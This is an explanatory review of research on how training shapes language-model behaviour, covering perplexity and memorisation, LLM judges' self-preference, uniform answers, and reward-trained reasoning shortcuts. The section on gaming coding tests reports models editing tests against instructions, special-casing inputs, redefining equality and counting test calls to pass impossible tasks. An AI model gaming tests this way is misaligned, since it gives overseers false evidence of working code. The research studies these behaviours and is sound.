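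A memorised 50-token passage can have a probability of only 10^−21 even when its tokens are fairly predictable. That probability, calculated with the model sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, corresponds to a perplexity of 10^(21/50), or about 2.6. The model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing such a passage. With 100,000 attempts per passage, it could reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word.

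So the memorised passages had lower perplexity than similar unseen writing. Inferring memorisation from low perplexity is much less reliable, because text can also be predictable when it follows a common pattern, repeats the prompt or states a well-known fact in new words.

### Resemblance without copying

Low-perplexity text could still resemble the training data more loosely, by using words in their usual combinations. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on over 1,400 saved versions of language models. They measured the probability each model assigned to particular words in sentences that were not in its training data, then tried to predict it from how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training text, and how close its meaning is to the context.

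Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log probabilities. Early in training, the probabilities most closely followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, and then of longer sequences. As training went on, the match with the shorter sequences weakened, especially in the larger models. All of these models had only been pretrained, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on leading models whose training text is secret.

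In this looser sense, likely text resembles the training data, as we would expect from next-word training. But the resemblance is in the wording, and good answers use ordinary wording too. "Drive, because the car has to be there" and "Walk, because it's only 50 metres" are both made of common word sequences, so we can't predict which one a model will write just from knowing that its output follows the usual patterns of English.

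## What models rate higher and what they choose when free to choose

To find out what models prefer, researchers have had them rate texts, pick between tasks and answer requests that many different answers would satisfy.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether such judges favour text they assign a high probability. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because an answer's position can affect the judgement.

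GPT-4 showed the strongest preference for its own writing. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. In one pair, a user had asked for a list of blue items. The human voter chose a plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer, which began by explaining that an AI can't see the objects around the user.

To see whether perplexity could explain this, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer at each level. For four of the six open models tested, the judge's choices depended on perplexity more than the human voters' did. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later showed the same pattern. For most judges, the pattern was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own,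 which suggests that models overrate their own writing partly because they find it likely.

The human votes control for quality. If likely answers were simply better, people should favour them as strongly as the model judges do. But the votes don't rule out other differences between the answers, such as length. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, as the GPT-2 test on Wikipedia passages showed, and model judges are known to favour longer answers. The study also could not test the perplexity explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable.

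Two other studies found a similar preference. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert raters did. The model judges also gave summaries lower marks when the source article had high perplexity, but the experts did not. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated likely sentences higher than humans did when grading grammar corrections and descriptions of data.

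### How much of the bias is likelihood?

A judge model may rate its own family of models highly because it is biased or because that family's answers are good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated these explanations by comparing different judges on the same answers. They used four families of open models from 2024 and had each family judge every pairing of the four. Qwen's answers, for example, earned 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. The advantage from a same-family judge averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families. It did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answer two human annotators preferred.

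Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that likelihood caused that share of the bias, since some other habit of a family could make its answers both more predictable to its own judge and more likely to win. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from random choice.

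*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found that perplexity explained less of their preferences. For one judge, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. That judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

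Some self-preference may not come from familiar wording. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer programs passed a set of tests, which the researchers could check by running the programs. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. But GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistake a failed test for a pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will misunderstand it again when grading.

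*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking for this problem by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows why such controls can matter. The apparent self-preference it found among ten judges came from real differences in quality and from two judges that gave nearly everything high marks.

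There is therefore good evidence that judges from 2023 and 2024 overrated likely text. It is less clear how much of the bias in newer judges comes from likelihood, partly because outsiders can't measure perplexity on most leading models.

### Search systems and the "perplexity trap"

Search systems built on language models often rank an AI-written version of a document above a human-written version with the same meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that low perplexity is the cause. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures to vary the perplexity while keeping the meaning, and human annotators checked the quality of the rewrites. With one search model, the average relevance score fell as the average perplexity rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. These correlations are between averages, which hide most of the variation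 between individual documents.

They also estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, this amounts to a simple ratio:

effect of perplexity = (AI score − human score) / (AI perplexity − human perplexity)

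For example, if the AI versions score 1 point higher and their perplexity is 2 points lower, the estimated effect is 1/(−2), or −0.5 points of score per point of perplexity. The estimates were negative in 16 of the 18 combinations of search model and dataset, and statistically significant in 10 of those.

The ratio's weakness is that it attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document shorter or its main point clearer, and the search model scores it higher for that reason, the formula still counts the increase as an effect of perplexity.

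Two later studies suggest that much of the preference for AI text comes from how developers train search models. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) examined search models before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and relevant passages. Before training, the model Contriever ranked the human version of the right document first for 27.7% of queries about scientific claims and the AI version first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other models had mixed preferences before training, and nearly all favoured AI text afterwards.

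Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity. For each pair of human and AI versions, they checked whether the version that was more predictable under the search model also got the higher relevance score. If low perplexity drove the ranking, this should have happened much more than half the time, but the rate stayed close to 50% and was often lower. For Contriever on scientific claims, it was 42.2% before the training and 46.1% after. To measure predictability, they had to reattach a word-predicting component to the search model, which may have made the measurement less accurate.

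*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the change. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant have lower perplexity on average than the rest, and AI-written passages have lower perplexity than human ones. A search model trained on those labels can learn to reward features that relevant passages share with AI text. Perplexity itself was only weakly related to the rankings. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033, which is at most about 0.1% of the variation. Most of that variation depends on whether a document is about the right subject, so a weak correlation could still decide which of two documents with similar scores ranks higher. But Xion and Nejdl compared versions with the same meaning, where such an effect should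 have been easiest to see, and did not find one.

### Choosing between tasks

These ratings don't show whether a model would choose easy work over hard work. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested this by offering its models pairs of tasks to choose between, as part of its research on whether models have preferences that matter morally. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests.

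Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported a weak preference for easier tasks, according to *do llms have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. Claude Opus 4 also mildly preferred tasks that let it write whatever it liked, but its choices had no measurable relationship with the subject or type of task.

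In 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Task Preferences*, a summary of one part of the card, describes a test in which models chose between tasks from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted their choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, so difficulty seems to have made a task more attractive to it. It was also the first model to show a significant preference for tasks that called for more independent work.

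The two cards suggest that next-word training does not always produce a preference for easy tasks, since both models had that training. They don't show whether either model would work thoroughly on the task it chose. Mythos Preview may also have preferred difficult tasks for a reason other than their difficulty, such as their usefulness.

### Picking one word

The clearest tests of free selection ask for a single word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 96 short requests, such as to name a tree, a tool or a painter, and made each request eight times. None of the requests asked for a dataset or project topic but, like a request for any dataset, they have many acceptable answers.

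The models mostly gave the same answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Oak was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit was not the main cause.

People also tend to name an oak when asked for a tree, so the models' answers need a human comparison. Parikh used an older study in which American students listed members of categories, counting only the first item each student gave. In the 20 categories the two studies shared, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

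| Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists, mostly named their own country, and took part around 2004. A more varied group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

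Parikh found that models chose the word most common in written text in only 14 of the 96 categories. When asked for a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times in 828, although "potato" is the more common word. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in written text among the 122 different words that models gave when asked for any word. The winning answer had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% it would have had if models had drawn from their own pool of answers in proportion to how common each word is.

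A model can therefore strongly favour a word that is not the most common one. A word's frequency in general text is an imperfect guide here, though, because the relevant measure is how often the word appears as an answer to similar requests. "Serendipity" is rare in most writing, but it may be a popular answer when people are asked for their favourite word.

The word models choose most often depends on the language of the request. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked models in 44 languages to pick a word, and "serendipity" was the most common choice only in English. In Russian and Spanish it was the word for "sun", and in Japanese and Polish it was the word for "cat".

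Many models can't choose evenly even when asked to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on requests where every option should come up equally often. More than 94% of the answers were the same option, although the models could describe the even distribution.

### Longer answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined longer answers, which leave room for variety in wording that one-word answers don't. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. They used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity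 above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison sets too easy a standard, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. They instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore explains a good part of the similarity, but not all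 of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model identify what each metaphor about time compared it to. The comparison was to a river in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. It is unclear how unusual this is, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece and neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received.

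Asking for originality helps only somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit and got 12 different ones, compared with 4 when the request was just for a fruit. However, 44% of the answers were durian, which suggests that a request for something unusual can still lead models to the most familiar unusual example.

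### Where the sameness comes from

One explanation is that the people who rate answers for post-training also favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the main evidence, which comes from the 2025 paper that introduced the Verbalized Sampling method. Raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Training a model on these ratings would make it favour familiar answers more strongly.

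A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. One common form of reward training penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs move from those of the original model. In the ideal result of that training, the probability of each answer is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters add a bonus of α × log(old probability) to the reward an answer deserves for its quality. Among equally good answers, the new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and an answer that was 3 times as likely as another becomes 9 times as likely. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, but it is built into the model, so a user can't simply switch it off.

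Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without more training. The user asks the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Raters' tastes can't fully explain the sameness, because some of it appears before models are trained on ratings. Parikh tested open models saved at each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% after training on example answers, then only to 57% after training on preferences and rewards. Part of the initial rise came from the model learning to answer questions. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, the base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories,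 and training on example answers didn't change that figure.

This suggests that most of the favourites came from pretraining and that post-training made the model choose them more consistently. "Serendipity" is an exception. The base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after training on examples it was the most common word, at 14%. The later training stages cut its share to 2%.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that found the opposite, that training on examples preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. The results may differ because of the models or the measure of variety. The paper also cites a study that traced a cliché in one open model's fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data. So a model's familiar choice can come from a fairly small set of examples that its developers chose,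 even if it isn't common on the web. Post-training also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to match.

### Common choices and easy choices

The one-word results are strong evidence that models converge on common choices, but not that they avoid effort, because writing "elm" takes a model no more work than writing "oak". If models gave the usual answer to save effort, letting them reason first should make their answers more varied. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning switched on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. On average, answers given with reasoning on were about one and a half times as common among the other models' answers as those given with it off.

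The common choice can also be the harder one, as it was in the rabbit problem. For example, a famous dataset may be harder to analyse than an obscure one with 50 clean rows, so a model that picked the more common option, the famous dataset, would have more work to do.

An experiment could separate familiarity from ease by offering a choice between a famous but difficult dataset and an obscure but simple one, then between a famous, simple one and an obscure, difficult one. Anthropic's tests measured how difficulty affected the choice of task, and Parikh's measured how far models converged, but neither set familiarity against difficulty. For Ding's example of a project on any dataset, the evidence supports the worry that many students who ask a model to choose will get the same few suggestions, but it gives no reason to expect the model to choose them because they are easy.

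## Shortcuts learned in training with rewards

Leaving out a page of reasoning saves a model a lot of computation, unlike naming one tree instead of another. Reward training could teach a model to skip the reasoning, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives that answer the same reward with or without it.

### How rewards change the probabilities

In a common form of reward training, the model answers each question several times and a program grades the answers. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. Many developers also add the KL penalty that came up with raters' liking for familiar text, with β as its strength, so training tries to maximise:

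average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence is an average over the new model's answers. For each answer, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. The average is zero if nothing has changed. The ideal result is the same formula as before:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with calculus. The idea is that, at the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the reward minus β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer.

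Suppose a familiar wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the right answer with 0.1, and only the right answer earns a reward, of 1. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the right answer's 0.1 by e², or about 7.4, which gives 0.74. Rescaling 0.74 and 0.9 to sum to 1 puts the right answer at about 45%, so even perfect training leaves the wrong answer more likely. Giving the right answer every time would raise the average reward by 0.9, but the penalty would be larger, at 0.5 × log(10), or 1.15. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the right answer reaches 99.96%.

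This resembles the tank-and-bank example, in which strong evidence could overcome a strong prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the connection exact by treating the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out, however, that two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds. If one right answer starts nine times as likely as another, it is still nine times as likely in the ideal result, whatever the value of β. So the formula adds no preference for easy answers, but it keeps any that the original model had. Actual training can be less balanced. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average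 reward pushes a model towards a few of several equally good outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure.

### Models that stopped using the reasoning format

In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training rewards an answer whether or not it comes with a separate reasoning section. (Policy optimisation is a technical name for training with rewards.) They trained six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, code and logic.

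Under the strict reward, a model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The flexible reward also accepted alternating stretches of reasoning and answer, or an answer alone. Any of these formats earned 3 points. A right answer earned 3 more, and a wrong one lost 5.

Sanyal and colleagues report that every model trained with the flexible reward ended up using the answer-only format. They had expected models to reason at length on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

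| Model | Strict reward | Flexible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| Yi 6B | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% | 86.4% |

Gemma-3 4B improved slightly, although Sanyal and colleagues write that the strict version did better for all models on this test. Across all four tests, accuracy was lower with the flexible reward in 21 of 24 comparisons and slightly higher in the other three. The average over all 24 was a drop of 3.6 points.

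The shortcut probably lowered the models' reward as well as their accuracy. The points for correctness average 2.57 per question at 94.6% accuracy and 1.91 at 86.4%. The format points were the same with or without reasoning, so if accuracy in training was similar, Gemma-3 12B could have earned more reward by reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the format reward gave a simpler and steadier training signal than the reward for correctness.

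The strict and flexible versions differed in their instructions as well as their rewards. The strict instructions required the model to reason first, while the flexible ones allowed it to reason if it was "not comfortable answering the question". Some of the difference in accuracy may come from that wording.

Some responses in the answer-only format still contained reasoning, which the model had moved inside the answer tags. Sanyal and colleagues print three examples, and two of them show this. One, about a chord of a circle, begins by finding the circle's area. The third gives only an answer, "10", to a problem whose solution is 13.

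### Easy, medium and hard formats

Sanyal and colleagues then rewarded three formats at once. The easy format required only a box around the final answer. The medium format also required answer tags around the box, and the hard format added a tagged reasoning section before them. The three rewards were equal, and an answer in the hard format received all of them because it also met the requirements of the other two formats.

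The easy reward rose first, usually levelling off within 200 to 300 training steps, and the medium reward rose next. Sanyal and colleagues write in their introduction that models never learned the hard format, but in their results they describe its reward as climbing last.

The design guaranteed part of this order. Every answer in the hard format also counted as an answer in the easy format, so the success rate for the easy format could not be lower than the rate for the hard format, whatever the training favoured.

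In a weighted version, the hard format earned four times the reward of the easy one and twice that of the medium one. The models still learned the easy format first, but after 150 to 200 steps the medium and hard rewards rose almost together, so the larger reward did affect later learning.

In the exclusive version, each answer could earn only one of three equal rewards, which avoided the overlap. Every run settled on the easy format, and the other two rewards never rose. This is more surprising because the instructions in this test asked for reasoning followed by an answer, as in the hard format.

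But the formats measured tags more than effort. A page of careful working that ended in a boxed answer would earn the easy reward. The pattern for the hard format did not allow even a line break between the reasoning and answer sections, though the strict reward in the main experiment had allowed one, so a model could follow the instructions and still miss the reward.

A model also learns little from a format it almost never produces. If 1% of its answers use the hard format and it gives five answers per question, only about 5% of questions would have a hard-format answer for training to reinforce. If the easy format appears among the answers to most questions, training can make it dominant before the hard one has been reinforced much.

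### Moving away from the original model

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether the shortcut was close to the models' original behaviour by training with the flexible reward under two KL penalties. With β at 0.1, the model moved further from the original than with β at 0.3, found the short format and earned more reward. In a separate run, the divergence from the original model rose sharply at around step 600, after which the reward jumped and the answers became much shorter.

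The shortcut was therefore not the original model's most likely text. If it had been, the model could have used it and incurred almost none of the heavier penalty. Ding treats low-perplexity text and the path of least resistance as the same thing, but here training made an initially unlikely kind of answer likely. The evidence is limited, because it comes from a few runs and any change of format increases the divergence from the original model.

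Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned from a yes-or-no reward, with no KL penalty, and others by imitating example answers. At the same level of success on the new task, the reward-trained copies stayed closer to the original model and kept more of their earlier skills.

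Training with rewards changes a model less than training on examples written by someone else, because the model learns from its own answers. Rewards can only reinforce something the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas someone else's example can be very unlike anything it would write. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by comparing four training methods. The two that used the model's own answers changed it less, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

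They also prove that, under certain conditions, training with yes-or-no rewards reaches the solution with the lowest KL divergence from the original model among all solutions that always earn the reward. This solution keeps the original model's successful answers in their original proportions and discards the rest.

### Can both results be right?

The nearest solution can still be far from the original model. Suppose that, before training, 10% of a model's answers use an acceptable answer-only format, 1% use an acceptable reasoning format and 89% use neither. If every acceptable answer earns the same reward, the nearest solution keeps the two formats in their original 10 to 1 ratio, so 91% of answers have no reasoning section. Its divergence from the original model is log(1/0.11), or 2.2. Always using the reasoning format would give a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

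In this example, the model has to move far to reach the shortcut, as Sanyal and colleagues found, but it would have to move further to use the reasoning format every time. The two sets of results on distance are compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues compared solutions that did equally well, while Sanyal and colleagues compared a run that found the shortcut with one that did not.

The results still differ from the theorem in two ways. The nearest solution would include some reasoning sections, but Sanyal and colleagues report that these disappeared. The theorem also applies to solutions that earn the full reward, but the answer-only models got more questions wrong than necessary. Settling the matter would require measuring how far the models trained with the strict reward had moved from the same starting point, which Sanyal and colleagues do not report.

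### Rewards that made answers longer

If reward training builds on what a model already does, it could make a model that tends to reason do so more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a long reasoning section. The researchers trained three sizes in the mode without reasoning and based the reward only on whether the final answer was right.

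All three wrote longer answers as they improved. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while its average answer grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Phrases that signal checking or rethinking, such as "wait", increased from 1.3 per answer to 13.

Much of this was a return to the model's other mode. Zhu and colleagues identified the part of the model's internal activity that differed most between the two modes. When they replaced that part in the trained model with the original model's values on the same text, accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, close to the original model's 19% on the same test, and the answers became shorter. They also exaggerated the changes that training had made to the model's weights, and the model then often wrote the marker that closes a reasoning section without having opened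 one.

Training with rewards can therefore push a model towards more work. The result probably differs from that of Sanyal and colleagues partly because reasoning helped more here. On these competition problems, the original model scored 74% with its reasoning mode and 17% without it. On the school problems, Gemma-3 12B could lose only 8 points by skipping reasoning, and it could earn a separate format reward either way. No experiment has yet varied how much reasoning helps while holding the rest of the set-up constant.

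A model can also collapse into short answers because of how training weights its tokens. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a model to begin each answer with a token that selected either short or long reasoning. The standard method averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer, so the selecting token has a weight of 1/501 if 500 tokens follow it and 1/5,001 if 5,000 do. The model therefore learns about ten times more slowly from choosing a long answer. With this method, the number of long answers fell below 10 within 120 training steps.

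Fang and colleagues' reward was also slightly higher for short correct answers, but the collapse stopped when they weighted the selecting token separately. The resulting model chose long reasoning for all of the competition problems and 13% of the school problems. This flaw can't fully explain the results of Sanyal and colleagues, because one of their three training algorithms gives every token in a group of answers equal weight, and they report the same collapse with it.

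### A theory of reasoning shortcuts

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for why rewarding only the final answer produces shortcuts. Their two main assumptions are that, on the training problems, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that genuine reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training should then favour the shortcut, which fails on new problems where it no longer matches the right method.

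More training data doesn't help if it is all of the same kind. If η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works, and δ is the smallest average error it makes on the others, the overall error is at least (1 − η) × δ. With η at 0.8 and δ at 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.1, however many similar examples the model is trained on. Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding each correct step would prevent this, because a shortcut can't produce a valid sequence of steps.

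One study tested three small models on 472 competition problems and on versions of them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. When trained on final answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% on the ordinary problems and 44% on the altered ones. When trained on individual steps, it scored 81% and 73%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

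The results support rewarding a model's steps, but they don't show that rewarding final answers created the shortcut. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the models before this training and few details of the training. A model may revert to ordinary arithmetic because of pretraining, as Qwen2.5 72B did in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues.

The theory's conclusion also follows closely from its assumptions, so its relevance depends on how often they hold. They did not hold in the flexible-format experiment, where reasoning still improved the reward. They are more plausible when a grader can't distinguish real work from an imitation.

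### Gaming coding tests

For example, developers often reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests. A program that passes without doing what the user asked gets the same reward as one that works. Exploiting a gap between the reward and the intended task is called reward gaming or reward hacking.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often finished models do this, using tests changed to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

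GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved repairing large pieces of real software, but only 2.9% of those that were short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, although they had been instructed not to. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. A few programs counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer accordingly.

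More capable models generally gamed the software tasks more often, though newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models tested all date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current models. No honest solution could pass the tests, and the honest choice was to report the contradiction or accept a failed test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would cheat when it could do the work honestly.

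The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of them under a loose prompt but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to stop and ask for human help. The same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

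## Shortcuts and saved effort in finished models

The contradictory coding tests did not settle whether a model skips work it can do. Testing this requires a task that can be solved in two ways, one with less effort than the other, and a model that can do both.

### Cues planted in the examples

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models rely on misleading cues. The researchers showed each model four short texts with labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and had it label another text. They had added a meaningless cue, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one of the two labels, say, the two positive reviews. They then put the same sentence at the end of *negative* reviews for the model to label. A model that relies on the cue would label these reviews positive despite their content.

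The cues lowered accuracy sharply. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, labelled 96% of ordinary film reviews correctly but only 62% of those with the misleading sentence. On another set of reviews, where the cue was a single common word, GPT-2 large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The link between the cue and the label caused these drops, since adding the cue only to the examples, or only to the new texts, changed accuracy by less than five points in nearly every case.

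Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. The largest of their four OPT models lost the most accuracy in six of eight comparisons, but the loss did not grow steadily with size. With the single-word cue, the second-smallest OPT model lost less than the smallest on all four sets of texts. Larger models may also follow the cue more because they are better at learning from examples of any kind. The word hardly affected the smallest GPT-2 model, but that model also labelled ordinary reviews no better than chance.

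The researchers planted these cues, and the four examples fit the cue as well as the content, so the examples did not establish which rule the researchers intended. The possible labels stayed the same and only the cue changed, so the experiment did not vary perplexity. Following the cue also saved no computation, because a model does the same amount of work whichever label it produces. The experiment is good evidence that models of the time picked up accidental patterns from a prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether they avoided unlikely text or hard reasoning.

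### Shortcuts that models left unused

In arithmetic, a shortcut can be a good method. A person who notices that 98 is close to 100 can work out 98 × 34 as 3,400 − 68 instead of multiplying digit by digit. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, gave five small models 4,800 problems, some with a shortcut like this and others with similar wording but no shortcut.

When prompted to reason step by step, the models used an available trick in only 20% to 39% of their answers to four-digit problems. When prompted to use easy calculations and estimation, they used one in 68% to 86%. So they could use the shorter method, but mostly took the longer one under the step-by-step prompt. With 16-digit numbers, which made the long method much harder, they used tricks in 37% to 59% of step-by-step answers.

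The figures are low partly because the models were following an instruction to work "step-by-step". They are also approximate, because GPT-4.1-mini, one of the five models, judged which answers had used a trick. But using the long method could lower accuracy. On eight-digit problems with a trick, the prompt for easy calculations raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points. Some of that gain may have come from the limit of 512 tokens per answer, which could have cut long calculations short.

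The models were poor at judging when a shortcut applied. When Zhuang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each problem had a much quicker solution, it answered yes every time, even for problems that had none.

Models may use a longer method partly because it can be easier to learn from text. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small networks to find the shortest route through a map of points arranged in layers. Each training example included written working, which was either efficient, completing each layer before starting the next in an average of 33 steps, or inefficient, following one route as far as possible and then backtracking to try others, in an average of 58.

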